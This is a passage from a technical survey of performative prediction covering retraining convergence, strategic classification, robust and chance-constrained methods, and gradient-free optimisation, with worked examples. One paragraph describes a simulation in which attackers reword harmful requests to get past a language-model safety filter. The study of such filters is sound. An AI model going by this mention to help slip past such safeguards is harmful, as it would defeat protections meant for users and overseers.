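A penalty can speed up convergence and still make the decision worse. In the display example with ε = 1/4, a penalty of x²/4 makes each round remove five sixths of the remaining distance to the stable point instead of three quarters. But it also lowers the stable effort from 1.33 to 0.8, further from the optimal effort of 2, and reduces actual profit from 0.89 to 0.64. The bound concerns the worst-case loss, so it does not rule out this drop in profit.

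In a credit-scoring simulation with 200 training examples and about 3,600 test examples, robust retraining did little better than ordinary retraining when applicants reacted weakly, but did consistently better over 50 trials when they reacted strongly. It still failed to converge when the reaction was too strong.

Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, also let the size of the ambiguity set depend on the model. Their method moves each data point to where the loss, minus a penalty of λ times the squared distance moved, is greatest. A higher λ means less protection, and λ can vary with the model's parameters. They prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the data's reaction to the model is weak enough. If the method finds the worst points only approximately, retraining ends up near the stable point.

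In Wang and colleagues' credit test, ordinary training produced the more accurate model after deployment when applicants did not react at all. The robust models were more accurate at every positive sensitivity they tried. However, they trained all the models on deliberately disturbed data, which suits a robust method.

### Limiting the chance of failure

Decision-makers who can accept an occasional failure can use a *chance constraint*, which requires only that a decision work with high probability, such as 95%. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies how to minimise cost under such a constraint when the decision also changes the probabilities of the uncertain outcomes. Its method looks for a stable point.

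Zhu and Han do not need a model of how the population reacts to decisions. In each round, they draw samples from the population as it responds to the current decision, then choose the decision with the lowest objective value among those that would have met the constraints in every sample. If the decision is a single number and the problem is convex, 90 samples give 99% confidence that the new decision would violate the constraints at most 5% of the time. But this guarantee applies to the population that produced the samples, and the new decision changes that population.

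Suppose the newsagent whose sales grow with the size of the pile wants to run out of at most 5% of issues, and counts every customer who asks for a copy. With 40 copies on display, demand is between 32 and 52, so the newsagent needs to order about 52 copies to cover 90 samples of this demand. Displaying 52 copies raises demand to between 41.6 and 61.6, so the newsagent runs out of nearly half of all issues.

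Repeating the procedure reduces the error. Zhu and Han prove that the decisions converge if any change in the current decision causes a smaller change in the next one, and if the number of samples grows slowly from round to round. Their proof also assumes that the decision based on samples approaches the one that exactly meets the chance constraint. This assumption fails for the newsagent. An order that covers every sample approaches the highest possible demand as the number of samples increases, so the orders tend to 100 copies. The newsagent then meets the 5% limit but pays for five more copies than the 95 needed.

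They illustrate the method by simulating a filter that blocks harmful requests to a language model while attackers reword the requests to get past it. The filter and the attackers' behaviour stabilised after several rounds. Neither the simulation nor the convergence proof covers attackers who change tactics for reasons unrelated to the filter.

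## Machine learning and the effect of retraining, 2018–2026

Developers often replace a predictive model with one trained on newer data because the old one has become less accurate. The old model may have caused some of this loss by changing people's behaviour. For example, applicants find out what raises a credit score, and drivers switch to the road that an app predicts will be empty. The new model then changes the data again. Machine-learning researchers have mostly asked whether the model eventually stops changing under repeated retraining, and how good it is if it does.

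### Applicants who react

The earliest papers on the subject dealt with opponents such as spammers. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) traces it to Dalvi and colleagues and to Brückner and Scheffer (2011), whose agents only want to mislead the learner. In 2016 Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters turned to people who want a particular result for themselves, such as a loan, and called the problem *strategic classification*. It is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and the other responds to that move. The decision-maker publishes a classifier h. A person with features a then changes them to the a′ that maximises

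h(a′) − c(a,a′),

where h(a′) is the value of the resulting decision to that person and c is the cost of the change.

Suppose a lender has two applicants at every whole-number credit score from 1 to 100. Those whose original score is at least 60 will repay, and raising the score does not change this. Each applicant is willing to raise their score by up to ten points to get a loan. With a cut-off of 60, the 20 applicants with scores from 50 to 59 all move up to 60 and get loans that they will not repay. The optimal cut-off is 70, because everyone who will repay can reach it and nobody else can. However, the 20 applicants with original scores from 60 to 69 then have to raise their scores to get loans they already deserved. Researchers call this kind of extra effort *social burden*.

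A lender that retrains stops raising its cut-off at 65, short of 70. At a cut-off of 60, 22 people score exactly 60 and only two of them repay, so the lender raises the cut-off to 61. Everyone who can reach the new cut-off moves up by a point, and the lender raises it again. When the cut-off reaches 65, the group at that score contains 12 people who repay and ten who do not. Raising the cut-off further would no longer improve results on the latest data, so the lender keeps it at 65 and continues to make ten bad loans.

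Now suppose one applicant in each pair never reacts. The table shows what happens if the lender always switches to the cut-off that would have made the fewest errors on the latest data.

| Cut-off in use | Actual errors | Best cut-off for the latest data | Errors it would have made on those data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 61 | 2 |
| 61 | 10 | 62 | 4 |
| 62 | 10 | 63 | 6 |
| 63 | 10 | 60 | 7 |

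The lender repeats this cycle forever, because each change looks like an improvement until the applicants react. Every cut-off from 60 to 70 leads to ten errors and none leads to fewer, so all of these are optimal points, but no cut-off is a stable point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a general result by Jagadeesan and colleagues (2021) that, under the standard assumptions, stable points can cease to exist as soon as some fraction of people do not act strategically.

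In the standard model, the decision-maker also has to know each person's cost of changing their features. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops this requirement. Its learner sees only the altered features and is judged by *Stackelberg regret*, the gap between its average loss and the average loss the best fixed classifier would have had, given how people would have reacted to that classifier. For example, suppose a lender uses a cut-off of 65 and everyone reacts to it. On the resulting data, a cut-off of 70 appears to make 20 errors, because it would reject 20 people who repay. If the lender actually used 70, it would make no errors, because people would react differently.

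A more basic objection is to the assumption that applicants are perfectly rational. Such an applicant with a score of 50 might gain ten points when the cut-off is 60 but do nothing when it is 61. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner doubt that real populations react so sharply. They also report that the optimal rules under this model impose the highest social burden within a broad class of alternative assumptions about behaviour. Jagadeesan and colleagues proposed adding noise to the modelled responses, which leads to less conservative rules. The rational model is still the usual starting point, including for *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), which looks for a behaviourally realistic alternative.

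### When retraining converges

The 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues assumes only a limit on how much the data change when the model changes, and two conditions on the loss function f. They did not model why people react.

The cost must be *strongly convex* in the decision: its curvature is at least γ everywhere, so that moving away from the lowest point always costs something. It must also be *smooth* in the outcome, in the sense that the gradient of f changes by at most β when ω changes by one unit. Finally, the distribution must have sensitivity ε, which means that

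W(P_x, P_y) ≤ ε|x − y| for all decisions x and y.

W is the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, the smallest average distance that outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If these conditions hold and

ε < γ/β,

there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

The proof compares two decisions, x and y. Let G(x) be the decision that retraining chooses from the data that x produces. Under P_y, the average gradient of f is zero at G(y). Replacing P_y with P_x changes the gradient there by at most β times the distance between the distributions, and so by at most βε|x − y|. But under P_x the gradient is zero at G(x), and strong convexity makes it grow by at least γ for every unit of distance from that point. At G(y) it must therefore be at least γ|G(x) − G(y)|. Putting the two together gives

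|G(x) − G(y)| ≤ (εβ/γ)|x − y|.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two decisions by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, retraining is a *contraction*, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it leaves exactly one decision unchanged, the stable point. After k rounds, the distance to the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the original distance.

In the display example, f(x,ω) = x²/2 − xω has a curvature of 1, and its gradient, x − ω, changes by one unit when ω does. So γ = β = 1, and the theorem requires |ε| < 1. (The theorem's own ε is always positive because the direction of the reaction does not matter.) Each retraining replaces x with 1 + εx, and repeating this converges exactly when |ε| < 1.

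Suppose customers dislike a hard sell, so that each unit of effort lowers mean interest by 1.2. Retraining then replaces an effort of x with 1 − 1.2x. Starting from 1, repeated retraining moves effort to −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 and 1.59, in ever larger swings. If effort cannot be negative, the shop alternates between an effort of 1, at which it loses 0.7, and an effort of 0, at which it earns nothing. Retraining never reaches the stable point, which is about 0.45. The optimal effort is about 0.29, at which the shop would earn about 0.15.

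The airline in the spiral-down effect was at the limit, since each extra protected seat raised its estimate of full-fare demand by one seat.

Without strong convexity, retraining may never settle, even when the model has little effect on the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that each retraining has to gain more on the current data than the resulting shift can take away, and the loss from the shift can be as large as the square of the change in the model. Strong convexity guarantees a gain of that order, but ordinary convexity does not. Suppose the cost is xω, x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and ω equals εx. After any positive x the best response is −1, and after −1 it is 1, so retraining alternates between −1 and 1 however small ε is. The lender's cut-off also keeps cycling, because the number of wrong decisions is not a strongly convex function of the cut-off. This happens even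 though applicants react weakly: when half of them react, raising the cut-off from 60 to 61 moves scores by only 0.1 points on average.

### How far from the optimum

Perdomo and colleagues also limited the distance between a stable point x_S and an optimal point x_O:

|x_O − x_S| ≤ 2Lε/γ,

where L is the most that the cost can change when the outcome changes by one unit. The argument is short. Let d be the distance between the two points. Under the distribution at x_S, the cost is at least γd²/2 higher at x_O than at x_S, by strong convexity. But once x_O has produced its own distribution, its cost must be no higher than that of x_S. The shift in the distribution therefore has to lower the cost of x_O by at least γd²/2, and a shift of size εd cannot lower it by more than Lεd. So γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives the bound.

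In the display example, L is the largest permitted effort, because one more unit of interest brings in x. If effort can go up to 2 and ε = 1/4, the point where retraining settles can be at most 1 away from the best decision, and the actual distance is 0.67. At ε = 0.05 the bound is 0.2 and the distance is 0.06. With ε = 3/4 and effort of up to 10, however, the bound is 15, which is too large to be useful because it exceeds the whole range. Retraining still converges, to an effort of 4 and a profit of 8, while full effort would earn 35. So a model can satisfy the convergence condition comfortably and still end up far from the best decision.

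Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a set of credit records with simulated reactions. A bank used logistic regression to predict who would default, and applicants could change some of their features but not whether they would default. Each applicant weighed a lower predicted risk against a penalty proportional to the square of the change. The best response was to shift each changeable feature by ε times the model's weight on it, so the researchers could set the sensitivity directly by choosing ε.

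Only the smallest ε tested, 0.01, was below γ/β. Retraining still settled within a few rounds when ε was small, and it diverged when ε was very large. The theorem has to hold for the worst reaction of a given strength, and these applicants' reactions were milder. Retraining could therefore work for a bank that doesn't meet the condition, but the bank would have to try it to find out.

### A bias that fades

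Full retraining requires the developer to find the best model for the whole distribution in each round. In practice most developers adjust a model in small steps, each based on a few data points. This is the Robbins–Monro rule applied to the gradient of f, except that every step changes the distribution of the next data point.

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, gave a simple explanation of why this can work. They compared each step with the step the developer would take if the data came from P_{x_S}, the distribution at the stable point. Nobody can sample from that distribution before finding x_S, but the average gradient under the current data differs from the gradient under P_{x_S} by at most εβ|x − x_S|. The shift in the data therefore acts like a bias that shrinks to zero as x approaches x_S.

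In the display example, the average gradient at x is x − x_S under P_{x_S} and (1 − ε)(x − x_S) under the data that x itself produces. With ε = 1/4, every step points in the right direction but is three quarters of the correct length, so the search takes somewhat longer. When a decision has many components, the bias can also change the step's direction. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao write ρ for εβ/γ and show that when ρ is below 1 and the decision is unconstrained, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is at least √(1 − ρ²). The angle is therefore at most 30 degrees at ρ = 0.5 and at most 82 degrees at ρ = 0.99. It stays below 90 degrees for every ρ below 1, so the step always makes some progress.

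This argument let them extend guarantees from ordinary stochastic optimisation to a whole family of methods, but the guarantees require a larger sample. Once the search is close to the stable point, the number of data points required is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ)². That is less than twice the number for a fixed distribution at ρ = 0.25, but 100 times as many at ρ = 0.9. Deploying a new model is often the expensive part, and they also showed how to reach the stable point with a number of deployments that grows only logarithmically, without using much more data.

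The formula also explains the shop whose customers dislike displays. With ε = −1.2, the gradient is 2.2(x − x_S). A full step down this gradient heads towards the stable point but is more than twice as long as it should be, so it overshoots. A manager who moved only halfway to the apparent best effort would go from 1 to 0.4 and then to 0.46, and would soon reach the stable point. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao saw something similar in a simulated strategic classification problem. Repeated minimisation oscillated wildly, but it converged once they added a strong enough penalty on the distance from the current model. They left open why this happened.

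This penalty differs from the one that robust retraining puts on the size of a model's parameters, because it is zero once the model stops changing and so leaves the stable point where it was. The penalty does not help against a strong reaction in the other direction. At ε = 1.5 the gradient is −0.5(x − x_S), so even the smallest steps lead away from the stable point.

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao knew the work in stochastic programming, and took care to separate theirs from it. An important theme of the older papers, they write, is to "utilize structural assumptions on how the decision variables impact the distributions". Consequently those papers "sharply deviate" from their own framework and from that of Perdomo and colleagues. A stochastic programmer writes down how P_x depends on x, for example by giving the probability that a reinforced bridge will fail. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao ask only for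 a number that the shift never exceeds. (*Strategic classification* also needs a structural model, since it derives the shift from people's utility functions, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out.)

A limit is much easier to defend than a full model, but it contains much less information. A shop that knows only that |ε| is at most 1/4 can be sure that retraining will converge. If ε is 1/4, the stable effort is 1.33 and the optimal effort is 2. If ε is −1/4, the stable effort is 0.8 and the optimal effort is 0.67. The limit is the same in both cases, so the manager cannot use it to work out even whether the stable effort is too low or too high. This is why Varaiya and Wets, who wanted to minimise F, had warned that averaging the gradient of f would no longer be enough.

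### Populations that respond slowly

In the basic framework, the data depend only on the model currently in use. But a music service's earlier recommendations also help form its listeners' tastes. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the next data distribution depend on both the current model and the current distribution. They generalised Perdomo and colleagues' convergence results to this case, using a definition of sensitivity that covers both influences.

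A slow response can make retraining more stable. Suppose that customers who dislike displays take time to react, so that each week mean interest moves only halfway towards the level that the current effort would eventually produce. A manager who starts with an effort of 1 and retrains every week finds mean interest at 0.4, then 0.46, then 0.45, and the process converges. The lag has the same effect as moving halfway each time. If the manager waited for the full reaction before each change, this damping would be lost and effort would swing from one extreme to the other as before.

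Speed can also determine which side leads in strategic classification. The decision-maker normally leads and the applicants follow, but *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that a decision-maker who updates faster than people adapt becomes the follower, because the applicants can then anticipate how the model will respond to them. In a case of logistic regression where people can change their features but not their true labels, both the decision-maker and the applicants prefer the equilibrium in which the applicants lead.

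When the population has a memory, the problem becomes a Markov decision process whose state is the entire data distribution. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains why general methods for such processes waste information here. After each deployment, the developer can use a sample of the current data to calculate how any other model would perform on that data, whereas a general reinforcement-learning method would use only the loss of the deployed model. The survey also points out that Brown and colleagues define the optimum as the best single model to keep in use permanently, though a sequence of different models might do better.

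Data may also depend irregularly on the whole history of models. For this case, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) replaces the stable model with a stable sequence of models. A sequence is stable if no fixed model would have had a lower total loss on the data that the sequence produced. The lender's cycle from 60 to 63 fails this test, because it leads to 40 errors in four rounds and a fixed cut-off of 62 would have led to 27 on the same data. The lender could discover this from its records only by looking at all four rounds together.

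### Neural networks and competing learners

Strong convexity is the assumption that developers are most likely to break, because the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by letting the distribution depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. People react to the scores they receive, so two networks that give the same scores have the same effect on them, even if their parameters differ. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction whatever the network's architecture, so a convexity condition on predictions can hold where the one on parameters fails.

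Li and Wai (2024) kept the assumption that the data depend on the model's parameters but dropped the assumption of convexity. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), Li and Wai proved that stochastic gradient steps still lead to solutions that are stable in a weaker sense. At such a solution, the average gradient is zero on the data that the model produces, but another model might do better on the same data.

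Khorsandi and colleagues changed the retraining rule so that it combines the results of several earlier rounds. In the shop whose customers dislike displays, choosing each new effort from the average of the last two measurements of interest would make the swings die out. Averaging would not have helped the airline, whose records already covered all past flights.

Competition adds a source of instability. Suppose two shops stand side by side, and the mean interest in each is

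1 + 0.5 × (its own effort) − 0.6 × (the other shop's effort).

Either shop would converge alone, since 0.5 is below 1. If both retrain at the same time, they can in principle stay at an effort of 0.91 each. But if one is slightly ahead, the difference between them grows by 10% each round. It keeps growing until one shop has an effort of 2 and the other has given up displays. Neither manager could foresee this from the effect of their own shop's effort alone.

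Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, give a condition for such cases. They let ε̂ᵢ be the most that the average gradient of learner i's loss changes when the combined decisions of all the learners change by one unit, and they let α measure the strong convexity of the game as a whole. Retraining converges if

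α > √(ε̂₁² + ε̂₂² + … + ε̂ₙ²).

For the two shops, α is 1 and the right-hand side is about 1.1, so the condition fails. If both coefficients were 0.25, the right-hand side would be 0.5 and the shops would converge.

The condition in the original theorem is also hard to check in practice. To check that ε < γ/β, a developer needs β, which depends on the range of outcomes that untried decisions might produce. The developer also has to estimate a Wasserstein distance, and the number of data points needed grows exponentially with the number of features. ε̂ uses gradients instead, which are easier to measure. Zhong and colleagues estimate ε̂ from the rounds of retraining so far, and adjust the learners' losses to raise α if it is too low. In their simulations of oil producers and ride-hailing firms, among others, this converged faster and to lower losses than five existing methods. However, the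 estimate covers only the decisions that the learners have already tried, so the reaction to other decisions could be stronger than estimated.

Real competitors are also not obliged to adjust their losses for stability. Fybish and Susnjak cite work on financial institutions that all forecast the same market, where the dynamics can become unstable.

### Which ancestors the field acknowledges

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner begin their history in 1928 with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered in 1954 that some forecast will still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. For example, if a candidate's share of the vote is 30% plus half of the published forecast, a forecast of 60% is right. The convergence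 theorem of 2020 is related to this result, but it replaces the single number with a model that makes a different prediction for each person, and adds a procedure for finding the stable point.

When a forecast affects the event it predicts, it can be perfectly calibrated and still be poor. Suppose that any probability a forecaster published for an event became its true probability. A forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated but have an average squared error of 0.25, the highest possible in this case, while forecasts of 0% and 100% would have no error. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that such cases exist under much stronger definitions of calibration.

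Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also credit sociologists and philosophers, including Robert Merton on self-fulfilling prophecies. They cite nothing from stochastic programming, dual control, revenue management or simulation-based gradient estimation. Until recently, they write, "the theoretical foundations of statistics and machine learning excluded" feedback between a model and its data. That is a fair description of supervised learning but too broad for statistics, where Robbins and Monro in 1951 let the experimenter's choice of dose determine the distribution of responses.

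Perdomo and colleagues cite no stochastic programming either among their 42 references. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao are the exception, as they cite five older works and refer readers to a recent classification of such problems. The omission matters because some of the older results are close to the new ones. The convergence results of Borkar and Varaiya for controllers and of Lee and colleagues for newsvendors both concern decisions that look right on the data those decisions produce. But neither group gives a limit as general as ε < γ/β, which applies to any reaction of a given strength.

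Fybish and Susnjak's review shows how the gap can persist. They divide shifts in data into exogenous and endogenous ones, as stochastic programmers divide uncertainty, but all 87 of their references date from 2020 or later. They searched three databases for English-language work published between 2019 and 2025, and narrowed 724 results to 84. They acknowledge that earlier research in other fields might have added something. Removing the date limit would have found little of it, because they searched for the words "performative" and "prediction", while earlier researchers wrote about decision-dependent probabilities, adaptive control and spiral-down.

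## Methods that seek the optimal point, 2021–2026

Retraining stops at a stable point because it leaves out the effect of the decision on the data. Since 2021, researchers have developed methods that estimate this effect and look for the optimal point. Most of these methods use existing techniques from simulation, control or pricing research. But while an engineer could calculate the effect of a decision from the simulation program, a bank or a shop has to measure it by trying different decisions on real people.

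### A score estimated from successive deployments

*Performative gradient descent*, the method of Izzo and colleagues, uses the score function. The developer has to know the form of the distribution, such as normal with a fixed variance, and x may change only parameters that the developer can estimate from a sample, such as the mean. The score also requires the rate at which those parameters change with x, which the method estimates by comparing recent deployments.

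In the display example, the manager starts at an effort of 1 and finds a mean interest of 1.25. An ordinary gradient step raises effort to 1.25 and mean interest to 1.3125. Interest has risen by 0.0625 for 0.25 more effort, so the manager estimates ε as 0.0625 / 0.25 = 0.25. The average gradient of f is now −0.0625 and the missing part is −1.25 × 0.25 = −0.3125, so the full gradient is −0.375. The next efforts are 1.625 and 1.81, and the search converges to the optimal effort of 2. With d parameters, this comparison needs at least d earlier deployments, so the search begins with that many ordinary steps.

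Sampling error makes the comparison much harder. If the manager observes 100 customers at each effort level and interest has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of ε from two levels 0.25 apart has a standard error of 0.57, more than twice the true value. The standard error grows as the steps shrink near the optimum. Longer steps reduce it, but if the response is curved, the slope between two distant effort levels differs from the slope at the current one.

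Izzo and colleagues proved convergence to a point where the gradient is nearly zero, assuming that the distribution is normal with one unknown mean, the cost is bounded and F is convex. The largest error in the measured mean, δ, limits how close the search can get. They recommend stopping when the gradient falls below a threshold proportional to δ^(1/5). Halving that threshold requires a δ 32 times smaller, and therefore about 1,000 times as many customers per deployment.

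In one simulation, a seller set the prices of five products between 0 and 5, and demand fell as prices rose. Full retraining kept every price at 5 because it treated demand as fixed, so a higher price always appeared to bring in more revenue. Performative gradient descent found the prices with the highest revenue. In a simulated spam filter, its loss was about 9% lower than that of gradient steps that ignored the spammers' reaction, and in a regression problem its loss was less than a tenth of that from gradient steps that ignored the reaction. The simulated data had the normal distributions that the method assumed, so the tests were easier than most real applications would be.

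### When people's reaction is a shift

*Outside the Echo Chamber* uses a change of variables. It assumes a *location-scale family*, in which the decision shifts outcomes, stretches them, or does both. For a single outcome and a single decision,

ω = m₀ + Mx + (s₀ + sx)ζ,

where ζ is noise with a fixed distribution and mean zero. With s = 0 this is the translation that Varaiya and Wets studied in 1988.

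The paper gives conditions under which F is convex. The main one is *mixture dominance*. For any decisions x, y and v, the expected cost of v under the distribution produced by a weighted average of x and y must be no higher than the same weighted average of v's expected costs under P_x and P_y. The display example meets this condition with equality, because the cost is linear in interest and mean interest is linear in effort.

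If mixture dominance holds, the curvature of F is at least γ − 2εβ, where γ is the curvature of f in the decision and β limits how fast the gradient of f changes with the outcome. So F is convex when ε is at most γ/(2β), which is half the limit below which retraining is sure to converge. In the display example, the curvature of F is exactly 1 − 2ε. When ε is between the two limits, retraining converges but F can be concave, as it was for the product that customers wanted only after seeing it.

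For some costs, F is convex however strongly the distribution reacts to the decision. If the reaction is a location-scale family and f also has a curvature of at least γ_z in the outcome, the curvature of F is at least γ − β²/γ_z, which does not depend on ε. When this bound is not negative, f is jointly convex in x and ω, which is the condition that Varaiya and Wets used. The squared error (ω − x)²/2 meets this condition because all three constants are 1, but the display cost does not because it has no curvature in ω.

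A convex F can still have a stable point far from its optimum. Suppose a market becomes more volatile as the forecast x rises, so that the outcome has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of x/2. Retraining settles at the mean of 10, where the loss, half the expected squared error, is 12.5. A forecast of 8 is off by 2 on average, but it reduces the standard deviation from 5 to 4 and the loss to 10.

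The paper's method for finding the optimum has two stages. In the first, the developer deploys randomly chosen decisions and fits M by least squares, then deploys x = 0 repeatedly to collect outcomes without any reaction. In the second, a computer adds the fitted shift to each of these outcomes and finds the decision with the lowest average cost. Plambeck and colleagues solved the same kind of second-stage problem in their 1996 scheduling model, where the shift was known. The developer acts on the fitted M as if it were the true one, which is called certainty equivalence. In adaptive control, this could leave a controller stuck with uninformative data, but here the developer runs all the random trials before acting on the estimate.

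Knowing the form of the reaction greatly reduces the data needed. For a model with d parameters, if the data have about as many dimensions as the model, the two-stage method needs a number of samples proportional to d/Δ to come within Δ of the lowest cost. General methods that use only observed costs need about d²/Δ². With d = 10 and Δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the two-stage method needs 1,000 samples and the general methods need a million.

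The difference was similar in the credit simulation that Perdomo and colleagues had used for retraining. The two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while a method using only observed costs had not fully converged after a million. When the researchers made the simulated applicants' reaction far stronger than the theory allows, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, and they could not get the other method to work at all. But the reaction was a pure shift, exactly as the two-stage method assumes.

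### Fitting a model that may be wrong

*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) studies what happens when that assumption fails. Its procedure also starts with randomly chosen deployments. The developer uses the data to fit any model of the reaction with a limited number of parameters, then minimises the expected cost under the fitted model.

Suppose mean interest in the shop is 1 + 0.4x − 0.05x², which peaks at an effort of 4 and then falls as customers tire of the display. The best effort is 2, with a profit of 1.20, and retraining would settle at 1.48, with a profit of 1.10. The manager assumes the relationship is a straight line. If the trial efforts are spread evenly between 0 and 4, a large sample gives the line 1.13 + 0.2x, and the manager chooses 1.89 and loses only 0.4% of the best profit. If they are spread between 0 and 10, the line is 1.83 − 0.1x, and the manager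 chooses 1.53 and loses 7%, almost as much as with retraining. More data would not reduce either loss, but a narrower range of trials would, because the curve is closer to a straight line over a shorter range.

Lin and Zrnic split the error into two parts in the same way. The *misspecification error* is the largest difference, over all decisions, between the true expected cost and the cost that the best-fitting model predicts. The *statistical error* is the largest difference between that model's prediction and that of the model fitted to n observations. The expected cost of the chosen decision exceeds the optimum by at most twice the sum of these two errors. The misspecification error does not depend on n, while the statistical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n under fairly general conditions.

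This bound can be far above the actual loss. With trials between 0 and 4 and unlimited data, it allows a loss of 1.07, almost the shop's entire profit, although the actual loss is 0.005. This is because the line fits worst at an effort of 4, which the manager would never choose. Lin and Zrnic also consider a population in which a fraction p of people behave in ways the model does not cover. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and p is 5%, the bound allows an extra loss of 0.2.

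*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds the distance between the chosen decision and the true optimum, rather than the difference in their costs. This bound requires strong convexity, because two nearly flat cost curves can be close together and still have their lowest points far apart. Since the true P_x is usually unknown, the paper suggests assuming that the fitted cost is strongly convex.

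In Lin and Zrnic's simulations with five and ten parameters, their method quickly reached almost the lowest possible cost when its model of the reaction was right. When the true reaction had a quadratic term that the model lacked, the method still converged quickly, but to a somewhat higher cost. Performative gradient descent and a method that used only observed costs improved slowly, and retraining soon settled at a suboptimal cost.

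### Using only the costs

A developer with no model of the reaction can try slightly different decisions and record what each one costs. Researchers call methods of this kind *zeroth-order*, because they use values of F but not its derivatives. Hikima and Takeda (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, estimate the gradient as

g = u (f(x + μu, ω) − c)/μ, with ω drawn from P_{x+μu}.

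Here u is a random direction drawn from a standard normal distribution, μ sets the size of the trial changes, and c is any number that does not depend on u or ω. This is Williams's REINFORCE rule with baseline c, applied to random changes in the decision.

The choice of baseline c can greatly affect the variance of a single estimate. In the original display example at x = 2, with μ = 0.1, using the expected cost as c instead of 0 lowers the variance from about 500 to about 400. If the shop also counts a fixed rent of 100 in its costs, the variance with c = 0 is nearly a million, although the rent doesn't change the best level of effort. Earlier zeroth-order methods for these problems used c = 0, and their guarantees get worse as the largest possible cost rises.

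Hikima and Takeda estimate the expected cost from old observations, because measuring it at every step would use up new ones. If a customer showed an interest of 1.4 when effort was 1.9, the manager can calculate what that customer would have cost at an effort of 2 if their interest had stayed the same. The result is slightly biased because a different effort would have changed the customer's interest, so the method gives more weight to data from nearby decisions and from larger samples.

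Their other method tries x + μu and x − μu and uses the difference in cost, which cancels any fixed cost. In the display example its variance is about 200, but it uses two observations. Averaging two estimates that use a perfect baseline would do equally well, so the method's practical advantage is that it doesn't need to estimate the baseline.

Both methods converge to points where the gradient of F is zero, which may be only local minima. In the worst case, halving the size of the remaining gradient can require 64 times as many observations, and doubling the number of decision variables can require about 23 times as many.

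Hikima and Takeda tested them on setting the prices of ten products for 40 simulated buyers, with typical prices taken from Japanese supermarket data for eight weeks. Each method could use 5,000 samples of demand. The two-sided method, with at least 30 samples for each price tried, earned average profits of 3.9 to 7.8, depending on the week. The method with a baseline did almost as well with the same number of samples per price, but lost money in four of the eight weeks with only one sample per price. A conventional method with c = 0 lost money in seven weeks. Part of the difference may come from the settings. The conventional method used μ = 0.001 throughout, while the new ones started at μ = 0.19, and the smaller price changes that come with a smaller μ give noisier gradients.

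To look for the best decision overall, a developer can treat the search as a *bandit* problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses an option and sees only that option's result. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner proposed such a method in 2022, and Hikima and Takeda adopted its idea of reusing old data. Old data are especially useful when the developer knows a limit on the sensitivity. Suppose the manager has measured a mean interest of 1.25 at an effort of 1, where the cost is −0.75, and knows that each unit of effort changes mean interest by at most 0.25. At an effort of 4, mean interest can be at most 2, so the cost must be at least 0. This is worse than −0.75, so the manager can rule out that effort without trying it. The same calculation rules out all efforts below 1 or above 3.

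The bandit method needs no model of the reaction and no convexity, but it needs a lot of data. Lin and Zrnic report that its excess loss after n samples falls roughly in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of parameters. Halving this loss takes 64 times as much data with five parameters and 2,048 times as much with ten. When fitting a model, halving the statistical error takes about four times as much data in either case. Lin and Zrnic therefore doubt that, with a realistic amount of data, the bandit method would beat even a badly wrong model.

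### Learning the reaction near the current decision

The shop that tested efforts over a narrower range chose better because a straight line fits almost any smooth curve over a short distance. Operations researchers have developed this idea into methods that repeatedly fit a local model of the reaction and use it to improve the decision. Liu, Li and Sen proposed one such method, coupled learning-enabled programming, in 2022. It converges in the limit, but its proof requires very large samples, according to Shen and Liu's *Learning-Based Surrogate Method for Stochastic Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2025).

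Shen and Liu assume that ω = r(x) + ζ, where r is an unknown smooth function and ζ is noise with a fixed distribution. At the current decision z, their method collects a sample of outcomes ωᵢ and estimates the slope R of r from trial decisions. The next decision minimises the average of

f(x, ωᵢ + R(x − z)) + (α/2)|x − z|²

over the sample. The first term predicts how each outcome would change if the decision moved from z to x. The second discourages large moves, for which the prediction would be unreliable. With R = 0 this would be retraining with a penalty on the distance from the current model, so the whole correction for the reaction is in the slope. In the display example, starting from an effort of 1, retraining without a penalty would move to 1.25. With the correct slope of 0.25, the same step goes straight to 2.

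The accuracy of R depends on where the trial decisions are. If the developer spreads them over the whole range, only a small share are close to z, and that share falls quickly as the number of decision variables d grows. With n trials, the error of the slopes then shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d+6)), so halving it with ten variables takes 256 times as many trials. Shen and Liu instead place the trials around z and move them closer as the number of trials increases. Halving the error then takes eight times as many trials for any d. Besbes and Zeevi's seller followed the same principle by comparing two prices close together.

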